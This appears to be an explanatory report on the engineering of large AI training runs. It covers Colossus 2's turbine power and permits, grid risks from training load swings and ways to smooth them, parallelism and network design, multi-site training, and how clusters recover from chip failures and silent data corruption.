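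The state's regulators have upheld an air permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 gigawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). A permit to run turbines now does not settle whether the company needed one earlier. By early November no court had ruled on whether xAI broke the law, and none of these rulings stops the turbines. If xAI loses, it may have to pay penalties or install better pollution controls, but it will still have started early.

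By the IEA's rule for spare capacity, 1,200 megawatts of turbines can reliably serve only 700 to 900 megawatts of demand. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's IT power alone at 1,246 megawatts. Memphis's utility supplies less than 160 megawatts to the company's two campuses in the county, which is too little to make up the difference. So the site is probably running with less spare capacity than the IEA recommends, or below its full power, unless it has supplies that outsiders have not identified.

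That would explain the company's interest in the grid. In August 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility for the region, approved more than 100 megawatts for a SpaceX affiliate that owns the site. The approval came 17 months after xAI bought the warehouse and ten months after the first chips were running. SpaceX will build the lines and transformers and pay a new data-centre rate that is 10% higher. On November 29 Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt connection would bring "almost a gigawatt" more. TVA has not confirmed that figure or given a date. Even a full gigawatt would not be enough for Musk's promised doubling of Colossus 2, which would add about 1,250 megawatts of computers before any cooling.

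### Why demand jumps during training

In each step of a training run, the chips compute and then exchange results, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is over. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports how this affected the power drawn by racks of H100s during a large training job. A chip draws close to its rated maximum while it computes, and little more than it does at idle while it waits for the exchange or for the system to save a checkpoint. Most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second.

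*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks, reports that an H100's power draw can drop by 80% almost instantly. For 100,000 of these chips, each rated at 700 watts, that is a drop of 56 megawatts. In an IEA example reported in New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings*, one block of a training site went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Power stations can't follow such changes because, according to NVIDIA, they take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

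The frequency of a cluster's power swings may matter more than their size. Grids have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can build up an oscillation because each pulse adds to it. Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges to avoid. Below 1 hertz, distant parts of a grid can oscillate against each other over long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 hertz, neighbouring generators can do the same. From about 7 hertz upward, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues and cracks. The power swings they measured overlap with the first two ranges. They also warn of shaft damage, but by their own figures most of the energy in the swings is below the third range.

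In January 2019, a faulty power station in Florida set off an oscillation in the grid that stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. The unit's output was swinging by about 200 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues note that a large training job could cause larger swings. The Florida incident did no serious harm, but *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes a blackout for millions of Americans as the worst case if AI training causes such swings.

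Utilities have since seen such patterns on their own lines. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review, describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Dominion recorded a regular 0.4-hertz cycle from a data centre, which engineers at first mistook for a grid stability fault. It also recorded a two-hour oscillation at nearly 15 hertz from an area with many data centres. The owner of the facility responsible traced that oscillation to its backup power units, so oscillations near data centres are not always due to training.

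Inference seems to cause less trouble with power swings than training does. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) finds no similar electrical pattern in inference, while the IEA attributes large, rapid swings to both. Uptime's view seems more plausible for the large, regular cycles, because users' requests arrive at different times and the chips are less likely to pause together.

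Load swings are hardest to manage at a site that runs on its own turbines, because it has no large grid to absorb them. Developers accept this problem when they use turbines to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Power Magazine reports that load swings often cause fatigue in the turbines, which leads to expensive repairs and unplanned stops. Batteries, such as the Megapacks at Colossus 2, are one way to manage the swings.

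### What it costs to smooth the swings

Engineers can fill the pauses with useless work. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each chip's activity about every millisecond. It multiplies matrices when activity drops and backs off when the real work resumes. It could hold a chip's power at up to 100% of the rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5%. In the base example of a 145-day run, a 5% slowdown would add about a week. The program also occupies ordinary processors, and if the filler work crashes, it can also crash the training job on the same chip.

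Companies already use this approach. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a version that Oracle could test quickly on its existing machines. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program completely removed the training pulses from a cluster's power use.

Nvidia has built another remedy into its GB200 chips. The operator sets how fast a chip's power may rise and fall, the minimum power it must draw, and how long it stays at that minimum after work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power on their recorded training job, the job used 10.5% more energy. The minimum can't be set above 90%, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so a chip's power can still vary by 20% of its rating. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the operator would need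 to run filler work as well.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of smoothing a training job's power draw. For a job that averages 100 megawatts, using 10.5% more energy costs about $15,000 a day at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. The job's chips lose about $2 million in value a day, so a 5% slowdown wastes about $100,000. Developers are therefore usually better off using extra power than losing computing time. The extra energy is used only when power draw dips, so it doesn't raise the peaks and the site doesn't need a larger connection.

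The chip feature has a limited lifespan, however, and estimates differ. Choukse and colleagues consider its lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but want more evidence from real use. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and does not consider the feature a practical long-term solution. Neither side is neutral, since Oracle was recommending its own software and some of the paper's authors worked for Nvidia, which makes the feature. Heavy training use could explain part of the difference.

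Batteries or capacitors in each rack avoid the waste. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute, which can also lower the site's peak demand. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply of this kind that turns a sudden drop in demand into a gradual change over tens of seconds. But racks have little room, the equipment is expensive, and smoothing the start or end of a run takes far more storage than smoothing the pauses within it. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack storage for the regular swings and chip settings or filler work for starts and stops.

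They also want a monitoring system as a last resort, which would slow the chips if it detected dangerous frequencies and disconnect part of the site if slowing them failed. In a synchronous run, cutting power to one hall can stop the work in all the others.

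## How do 100,000 chips work on one model?

Engineers divide both the training data and the model among a cluster's chips, and each way of dividing them creates network traffic. That traffic is a growing problem because network links have improved more slowly than chips. Between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024), arithmetic became 7.2 times faster but the links between servers became only twice as fast, according to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025).

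### One training step

Each training step processes one batch of data. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* puts the usual batch size for recent language models at 4 million to 60 million tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the base example (one trillion parameters, 83 trillion tokens and 100,000 chips) would take about 1.4 million steps of nine seconds each.

A step has four parts:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by large tables of parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. At the end, the chips calculate the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text.
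2. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate a gradient for every parameter. The gradient is the amount by which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
3. Chips that worked on different parts of the batch have different gradients, so they exchange and average them. This is a collective communication called an all-reduce.
4. The chips use the averaged gradients to update the parameters, and the next forward pass starts from the new values.

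The rule that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token comes from adding up the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOP. The backward pass takes another four because the chips calculate gradients for both the parameters and the activations.

A single chip can't hold a large model during training. Hugging Face counts 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for running averages used in the update. A trillion parameters therefore need 16 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, with about 60 available for training, so the model would fill about 270 GPUs before they stored any activations. To save space, engineers often discard activations during the forward pass and recalculate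 them in the backward pass. MFU doesn't count this extra arithmetic as useful work.

### Four ways to divide the work

In **data parallelism**, each copy of the model works on its own part of the batch, and the copies exchange only gradients. The gradients of a layer are ready as soon as the backward pass has gone through it, so the chips can send them while they work on earlier layers. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, works out when the arithmetic takes long enough to hide the exchange. In the backward pass, a chip performs 4 FLOP per parameter for each token. To average the gradients, it moves about 4 bytes per parameter, however many tokens it has processed. The exchange is therefore hidden when:

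> tokens per chip > FLOP per second per chip / bytes per second of its links

Each of Google's TPU v5p chips needs at least 2,550 tokens per batch to keep sending data from taking longer than the arithmetic, or 850 if the chip uses its links in all three directions. At 850 each, 100,000 chips would need a batch of 85 million tokens. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch, because beyond some size the extra tokens barely improve the gradients. If the batch stays the same and the number of chips doubles, each chip has half as much arithmetic to do but the same amount of data to send. Data parallelism alone therefore becomes inefficient as a cluster grows.

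The simplest form of data parallelism also requires every chip to hold the whole model. In a variant called fully sharded data parallelism, each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the rest of each layer's parameters from other chips just before it needs them.

In **tensor parallelism**, several chips share the multiplications within each layer. They have to combine their activations before and after each block of calculations, and the next calculation can't start until they finish. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that, for most models, communication becomes the bottleneck once a layer is split over more than 8 to 16 chips.

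In **pipeline parallelism**, each group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next group. This needs little traffic, but the groups spend time waiting for one another. The last group waits for the first activations to reach it, and it finishes before the others because the backward pass runs in reverse. The first group works at the start and end of the step but waits in between for gradients. Engineers therefore split the batch into small portions and feed them in one at a time. With *p* groups and *m* portions, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With 16 groups, that is 48% for 16 portions and 10% for 128. More complicated schedules, such as the one DeepSeek developed, fill most of the remaining gaps by reordering parts of the backward pass.

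**Expert parallelism** places a model's experts on different chips. Experts are separate sub-networks within a layer. Models of this kind have them in many layers, and each token goes to only a few of them. In each of these layers, every chip may have to send tokens to every other chip in the group and get the results back. How much each chip sends depends on the text, so engineers can't plan the traffic exactly. All the experts also have to stay in GPU memory, even though each token uses only a few, according to the reference page *expert parallelism*.

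Large runs almost always combine several of these methods, as the AIH Training Team notes in *MoFa* (2025). The main decision is then which chips should do which kind of exchange, and that depends on how the network is built.

### Meta's network

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network on which Meta trained its Llama 4 models. Each building has three layers of switches. A rack switch connects the GPUs in a rack, cluster switches connect the racks in an "AI zone", and aggregator switches connect the zones. Direct links between the aggregator switches join nearby buildings, and Meta can add more buildings over time.

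The links between zones are over-subscribed, meaning the GPUs in a zone can together send more data than the links out of it can carry. At Meta's ratio of 1:2.8, if every GPU sent data to other zones at full speed, the links could carry 36% of it. Each GPU would get about 18 GB per second of the 50 GB per second that its 400-gigabit link can move. The same ratio applies between buildings. Full capacity everywhere would need many more switches and cables, and most traffic stays within a zone. Meta's network for Llama 3 had a ratio of 1:7, which left each GPU 14% of its full speed when all of them sent data between zones at once. Meta added capacity because larger runs send more data between zones.

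Distance also adds delay, since messages pass through more switches and longer cables. The delay between racks in the same zone is 7 times as long as within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. A longer delay hardly matters for an exchange that happens once per step and overlaps with other work. It matters more for tensor parallelism, which can need hundreds of exchanges per step, because the chips often have to wait for each one.

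Meta therefore keeps tightly coupled work close together. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The engineers divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, called replicas, each holding a full copy of a model with several trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism, pipeline parallelism and the sharing of parameters took place within a replica. Each replica stayed in one building, so only the gradient exchange between replicas crossed between buildings.

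The GPUs averaged about 450 trillion FLOP per second each, or 4.4 × 10^19 for the whole cluster. That is slightly more than the 4 × 10^19 assumed in the base example, so the assumption is realistic for a network spread over four buildings. But Meta ran the full-scale test only once and briefly, and the figure excludes time lost to failures.

### How much data the chips send

To see how much the traffic differs in the base example, suppose the trillion-parameter model runs on Meta's 12 replicas and each gradient takes two bytes. The gradients in each replica then total 2 terabytes, and each of its 8,192 GPUs is responsible for an equal share, or 244 megabytes (MB).

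The GPUs that hold the same share in the 12 replicas form a ring and cut the share into 12 pieces of about 20 MB. In each round, every GPU passes one piece to its neighbour. After 11 rounds, each GPU has the complete sum for one piece, and 11 more rounds distribute the sums to all of them:

> 22 rounds × 20.3 MB = 447 MB sent by each GPU

Salpekar and colleagues measured speeds of about 40 GB per second or more for such exchanges between zones. At 40 GB per second, the exchange takes 11 milliseconds. If all the GPUs sent data at once and the over-subscribed links limited them to 18 GB per second, it would still take only 25 milliseconds of a nine-second step.

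The traffic within a replica is much heavier. Suppose that the model has 128 layers, each 25,000 numbers wide, and that the batch is 60 million tokens. Engineers could divide a replica by splitting each layer over 8 GPUs, dividing the layers into 16 pipeline groups and sharing the data among 64 such sets (8 × 16 × 64 = 8,192). How To Scale Your Model's formulas, which cover only part of each layer, then give these minimum amounts:

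| Exchange | Sent per GPU per step | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 110 GB | Within a server |
| Fully sharded parameters and gradients | 47 GB | Within a zone or building |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 GB | Between racks, sometimes between zones |
| Gradients between replicas | 0.45 GB | Between buildings |

At 18 GB per second, the tensor traffic would take six seconds of the nine-second step. Links within a server are about eight times as fast as the ordinary network, so the traffic takes about a third of a second there, and the GPUs can overlap part of that time with arithmetic. Pipeline traffic is small enough to send between buildings, but shorter distances are still better because the next group of chips has to wait for it.

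This layout makes it easier to build a cluster in stages, because the 100,000 GPUs don't all have to be in one hall. A new building can run complete replicas of the model, and its links to the other buildings need to carry only a small part of the traffic.

### What better communication software gained

Si and colleagues found that Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, used the long links poorly. NCCL copies data into a buffer before sending it and out of another buffer on arrival. The copying takes up memory and some of the GPU's processing units, leaving less capacity for training. Meta's library, NCCLX, lets the network hardware move data directly from one GPU's memory to another's, while an ordinary processor manages the transfer.

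At first, this direct method gave disappointing results because the GPUs sent so much data at once that it piled up in the switches. The engineers then limited how much data could be in transit on each connection. They set higher limits for connections between distant GPUs, since a longer link needs more data in transit to be fully used. Together with other changes, this cut the backlog in the switches to about a tenth of its level in Llama 3 training.

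NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. A 12% reduction would cut the base example from 145 days to 128, as much as adding nearly 14,000 chips. That is Meta's best case on its own network, and other companies may gain less. NCCL also has a direct-transfer mode that was about as fast as NCCLX in Meta's tests, but Meta couldn't use it in production because it worked poorly with its memory management.

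Job startup time improved more. With 96,000 GPUs, NCCL needed more than four minutes to set up communication, and NCCLX was up to 11 times faster, though that figure covers only the first and largest communication group. Salpekar and colleagues still measured about 200 seconds to start all the connections on 98,000 GPUs with a customised version of the library. A full restart after a failure repeats that delay.

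Good software can't fully make up for a bad link, because many collective communications finish only when the slowest part does. In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 GPUs and cut the capacity of one GPU's link by 50% to 88%. With a fixed communication plan, the whole group slowed to the speed of that link. A new plan that routed data around it was up to 7.1 times faster. The simulation was far smaller than a 100,000-GPU cluster, which has many more links that can slow down, and a weak link may not trigger any alarm.

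### InfiniBand and Ethernet

Builders usually connect the servers with either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and Nvidia is its main supplier. An InfiniBand switch sends data only when the next switch has room for it, which prevents most losses from congestion. Ethernet is the usual standard for data centres, and many companies make equipment for it. Both can move data directly between two machines' memory. On Ethernet this method is called RoCE, and it needs more care to prevent congestion.

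Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs uses RoCE, with switches that can store large bursts of data. Colossus 1 also uses Ethernet, in Nvidia's Spectrum-X version. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that some companies had chosen Spectrum-X over InfiniBand, so Ethernet's success has not necessarily reduced Nvidia's sales. Nvidia said that year that Spectrum-X achieved 95% data throughput at Colossus, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. This is the vendor's own comparison, and the 60% figure may not apply to a network tuned as carefully as Meta's.

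Meta's experience is better evidence because the company used both InfiniBand and Ethernet. In 2024 it had two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, one with InfiniBand and one with RoCE, which runs over Ethernet, and said that neither had a network bottleneck in large training jobs. Ethernet therefore seems good enough for a company with enough network engineers, and its wider choice of suppliers can help when equipment is scarce. A company without that expertise may prefer to pay for InfiniBand and do less tuning itself.

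### Training at several sites

A developer can also split one run among data centres in different cities. The simplest way is to keep all the sites synchronised and send only gradients between them, as Meta does between buildings. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres this way.

A relatively small connection between two sites is enough. If the sites split the training run in the base example and each first adds up the gradients of its own replicas, each has to send the other 2 terabytes per step. To do this during the backward pass, which takes about six seconds, the connection has to carry 2.7 terabits per second in each direction. Seven of the 400-gigabit links that each serve a single GPU could carry this. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so distance adds little to a nine-second step.

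A company with its own fibre can therefore train in step across distant sites. This is much harder for a developer with an ordinary connection, because at 10 gigabits per second the same exchange would take 27 minutes per step. Staying in step also means a power cut or a slow group of chips at one site holds up the others.

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far each copy has moved from the starting point and average the changes:

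> new shared parameters = old shared parameters + η × average change across the sites

Here η sets the size of the update. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. The sites start the next round from the new shared parameters. In the base example, exchanging data every 500 steps means sending the 2 terabytes once every 75 minutes, so a connection of 3.6 gigabits per second is enough.

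In the original experiments, eight workers exchanged data every 500 steps and matched ordinary synchronous training, but the largest model had only 400 million parameters. Google researchers tested models with up to a few billion parameters in 2025 and found that any loss in quality shrank as the models grew. Prime Intellect used the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, with up to 14 servers on three continents taking part at once. By the six-FLOP rule, that run needed about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth as much as the base example.

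These results make infrequent exchange promising, but they don't show how good a frontier model trained this way would be. The copies drift apart between exchanges, adding sites can worsen the loss in quality, and developers have extra settings to tune. Salpekar and colleagues note that almost no company can afford several full-scale experiments, so developers usually tune their methods on small models. A developer with enough fibre would therefore have good reason to synchronise the copies at every training step, at least for its most important runs.

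Dividing a training run among several sites could make the build much faster. At Colossus 2, the first 335 megawatts took eight months and a full gigawatt took 16. Three sites like that first stage, built at the same time, could together reach a gigawatt in eight months. The developer would need a suitable building and power supply at each site, a connection between the sites, and enough chips and crews to build all three at once. If chip supply is the limit, dividing the run saves no time.

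## What happens when chips fail in the middle of a run?

In synchronous training, one failed chip stops all the others. Software then has to find a replacement, reconnect the chips and restart from a checkpoint, which takes up to ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs. A cluster of that size probably has a failure every 18 to 50 minutes, so the base example can take five months or eleven, depending on how the cluster recovers. Some faults are harder to notice because the chip keeps running but gives wrong results, which can damage the model.

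### Why failures become frequent

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped about every three hours, although a single server with eight GPUs would have gone almost nine months between failures. If servers fail independently, their failure rates add up:

> time between failures = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day)

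Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested this on 11 months of records from two Meta clusters. Jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. The ratio is 145, close to the 128 that the formula predicts. The records cover jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs, so estimates for larger jobs are extrapolations. At Llama 3's rate of 3.8 failures per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes.

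Meta has since become better at preventing failures. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later training job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had an effective training time of 95% to 97%. Hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions in both cases, but the main faults changed:

| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
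| GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal data bus | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |

Processor faults fell because Meta dealt with specific causes and removed faulty GPUs quickly. Some of the new failures came from a firmware bug that left drives unable to write. Such problems can change a cluster's failure rate within months. On the larger cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day within a year, partly because of a driver bug and a few servers with bad network links.

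At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes, citing their own estimates and production data, but they do not explain the difference. Their figure works out to about 6.4 per 1,000 servers a day, almost the same as the average of 6.5 on the larger research cluster. Meta may have based its estimate on that cluster. If so, the estimate is probably pessimistic, because the cluster had older A100 chips and ran a wide mix of jobs. The smaller research cluster, with the same kind of chip, had a rate of only 2.3.

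A few bad servers can cause many of the failures. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemons" among roughly 3,000 servers. These 40 kept causing jobs to fail, although routine health checks did not identify them. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a Korean cluster of 63 servers. Operators there excluded faulty, slow or suspect servers from jobs, and three servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

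### How often to save

After a failure, a run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. Frequent saving reduces that loss, but training usually pauses during a save. Suppose each save takes time δ, failures come every M on average, and the run saves at intervals of T. The pauses then take up a share δ/T of the run. Each failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another T/(2M). The total is lowest when these two costs are equal:

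> T = √(2 × δ × M)

The lowest possible cost is then √(2δ/M) of the run.

On Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and runs ended abnormally about every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes for most of the run. Saving every 45 minutes would have cut the share of time lost to saving and redoing work only slightly, from 2.2% to 1.3%.

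The same 18-second pause wastes a much larger share of the run at 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval between saves is 3.3 minutes, and saving and repeated work still take up 18% of the run. Developers therefore try to save without stopping the GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies each GPU's share of the model's state into ordinary memory while training continues. It also sends a copy to another server, chosen so that both copies are unlikely to be lost together. The GPUs pause for only 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. With a pause of 0.02 seconds, the formula gives a best interval of 6.6 seconds. This is shorter than the nine-second step in the base example, so it makes sense to save after every step. ByteDance does this, and it slows training by less than 1%.

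Saving more often does not shorten the restart. The square-root rule also assumes that restarts are short compared with the time between failures, which is no longer true at this size. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that includes the restart. With an 18-second save and a ten-minute restart, the best interval between saves rises from 3.3 to 4.4 minutes, but the cluster is still idle for ten minutes after each failure.

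### How Meta keeps the rest of the cluster training

Salpekar and colleagues measured how long each part of the ten-minute restart takes. Finding a replacement server can take up to five minutes, though keeping spare servers ready avoids most of that delay. Reconnecting the GPUs adds the 200 seconds mentioned earlier, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs. The software and the checkpoint must then load, and the first step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

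Meta's alternative uses the 12 replicas described in the previous section. Only the replica with the failed chip has to restart:

1. When a GPU fails, its replica stops taking part in the gradient exchange. The other replicas wait 60 seconds before they continue without it.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its own GPUs completed the exchange. If they did, it updates its parameters. If not, it discards its gradients and repeats the step.
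3. The 11 surviving replicas keep training while the system replaces the failed server and restarts the twelfth replica.
4. The restarted replica copies the latest state directly from the others. If they are training step 100, it copies the state from the end of step 99.
5. At the end of step 100, the 11 replicas send their gradients and the returning replica sends zeros.

Adding zeros doesn't change the sum, so all 12 replicas receive the same gradients and apply the same update to the same parameters. The returning replica is now up to date without having trained on any data in step 100, and it takes part in step 101 as normal. It later works through the data it missed, so the run doesn't skip or repeat any.

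Standard communication software can't add or remove members in this way, so Meta wrote its own for the exchange between replicas. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost in each failure, but every replica has to hold the whole model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

Before the GPUs were available, Meta's engineers simulated a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors and found that the replicas needed nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later gave the same result.

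In the test on 98,000 GPUs, the engineers shut down one replica on purpose. Training stalled for about three minutes when it failed and for another 100 seconds when it came back. Meta's power-smoothing software added 45 seconds to the first stall when all the GPUs stopped at once, and a bug added another 45. The engineers fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power-smoothing delay, but they had not yet repeated the test at full scale. Their figure of three minutes in total per failure seems to assume that both fixes work.

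The replica needs ten minutes to recover in all, so the cluster stalls for three minutes and runs with 11 of its 12 replicas for seven. In the remaining eight minutes all 12 are training:

> (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, but only 11/12 gives its result of 80%. Applied to the 145-day run in the base example, which assumed no lost time, the two methods give very different lengths. The difference also depends heavily on the failure rate:

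| Time between failures | Recovery | Effective training time | Length of the 145-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | Full restart | 44% | About 330 days |
| 18 minutes | Meta's method, stalls as measured | 72% | About 200 days |
| 18 minutes | Meta's method, with fixes | 80% | About 180 days |
| 50 minutes | Full restart | 80% | About 180 days |
| 50 minutes | Meta's method, with fixes | 93% | About 156 days |

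Meta's method saves about five months if there is a failure every 18 minutes, and less than a month if there is one every 50 minutes, which is still a lot for a software change. The full-restart figures slightly understate the time lost, because the ten minutes don't include repeating the steps since the last checkpoint. Meta's new system normally saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A fully synchronous run that saved so rarely would often fail before the next checkpoint.

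The method could also affect the model, since the amount of data in each step changes whenever a replica drops out. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, with models that use three billion parameters per token. They removed up to three replicas at a time for up to 4,000 steps. Progress fluctuated more over short periods, but the finished models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. Making smaller parameter updates while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuation. The result is encouraging, but these models were hundreds of times smaller than the one in the full-scale test, which was too short to measure quality.

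### How other developers recover

Google has used a similar method in production. When part of the cluster fails, the system described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) continues with fewer groups of chips. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines would take ten minutes or more. During the repair, training continues at about 97% of full speed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives an effective rate of 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for the earlier Gemini 1.0, which used fewer chips. At 93%, the base example would take 156 days. Google's 93% is stronger evidence than Meta's 80% because it comes from a complete training run. The quality of Gemini 2.5 also suggests that this kind of recovery did not seriously harm the model. Google reports that each group had 8,960 chips, but not how many groups it used.

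ByteDance still restarts the whole job but tries to make restarts rare and quick. Wan and colleagues report an effective training time of up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The main principle is to remove suspicious servers first and find the exact fault later. If a job hangs, the system looks for servers whose software is behaving differently from the majority. It then removes their whole group, often eight servers when only one or two are faulty, and replaces it with spare servers that are already tested and loaded with the software. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which means four for a job on 1,024 servers.

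Some interruptions are manual restarts to change code or data, which made up 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform. To avoid extra stops, the platform waits until the next failure to install less urgent changes.

ByteDance's 97% would probably not be achievable on 100,000 GPUs. The three-month job had 175 incidents, or about one every 12 hours. If it lost 3% of its time, each incident took up about 22 minutes on average. That is longer than the 18 minutes Meta expects between failures on a cluster ten times as large. ByteDance's methods for finding faults would still be useful at that scale, but the developer would also need a way to keep most of the cluster training when part of it fails.

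Lee and colleagues propose to do this by giving each group of chips some data that other groups also have, instead of relying on fast repairs. Normally each group processes only its own portion. If a group fails, the remaining groups process the missing data, so the gradients in each step remain complete. This avoids the question about model quality that Meta's method raises, but once failures accumulate, each step takes about two to three times as much computing. The method therefore makes sense only if failures would otherwise waste more than half of the run, and at 100,000 GPUs Meta's method seems to need much less computing. Lee and colleagues focus mainly on clusters of 600,000 GPUs, where they expect a failure every five minutes and a full restart to take more than an hour. In their simulations, the method cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with ordinary duplication.

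How well a recovery method works also depends on how engineers have divided the model. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight methods on seven arrangements and found that none was best in all of them. Keeping a copy of the model's state in another machine's memory slowed training by 3.7% in one arrangement and 176% in another. The tests used only eight GPUs, so the exact slowdowns are a poor guide to those on a large cluster, but a developer that changes how it divides a model may also have to change how it recovers from failures.

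### Slow chips

A chip that slows down without failing can be harder to find than one that stops. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four GPUs that pass data around a ring. If one sends its data late, the next has nothing to pass on, and after three rounds all four are behind. In a large job, the delay can spread through the whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds. Every chip then looks slow, and ordinary performance figures don't show where the problem began.

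To find a slow GPU, Meta looks for the one that spends the least time in data exchanges, because a slow GPU arrives last, when the others are already waiting. ByteDance's Mycroft system tracks small pieces of data through each exchange. In six months of use, it detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and identified the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60%.

Replacing hardware doesn't always fix slow training. Lablup cites a study of production training in which slow parts affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU time, mainly because work was divided unevenly and the software paused. Midday heat also slowed the GPUs training Llama 3, causing training speed to vary by 1% to 2% over the day.

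A slow chip still gives correct results, so it mainly threatens the schedule. A chip that makes mistakes at full speed is more dangerous.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. GPU memory has error-correcting codes, which add spare bits to stored data so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that these codes don't protect the calculations themselves. A worn or badly made processor can multiply two correct numbers and get a wrong answer, which the memory then stores without detecting an error.

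Such errors are rare on any one chip. Google expected them to affect the training of its largest model every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Llama 3's training had six detected cases in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have one detected case about every day and a half, or around 100 in 145 days, not counting any that go unnoticed.

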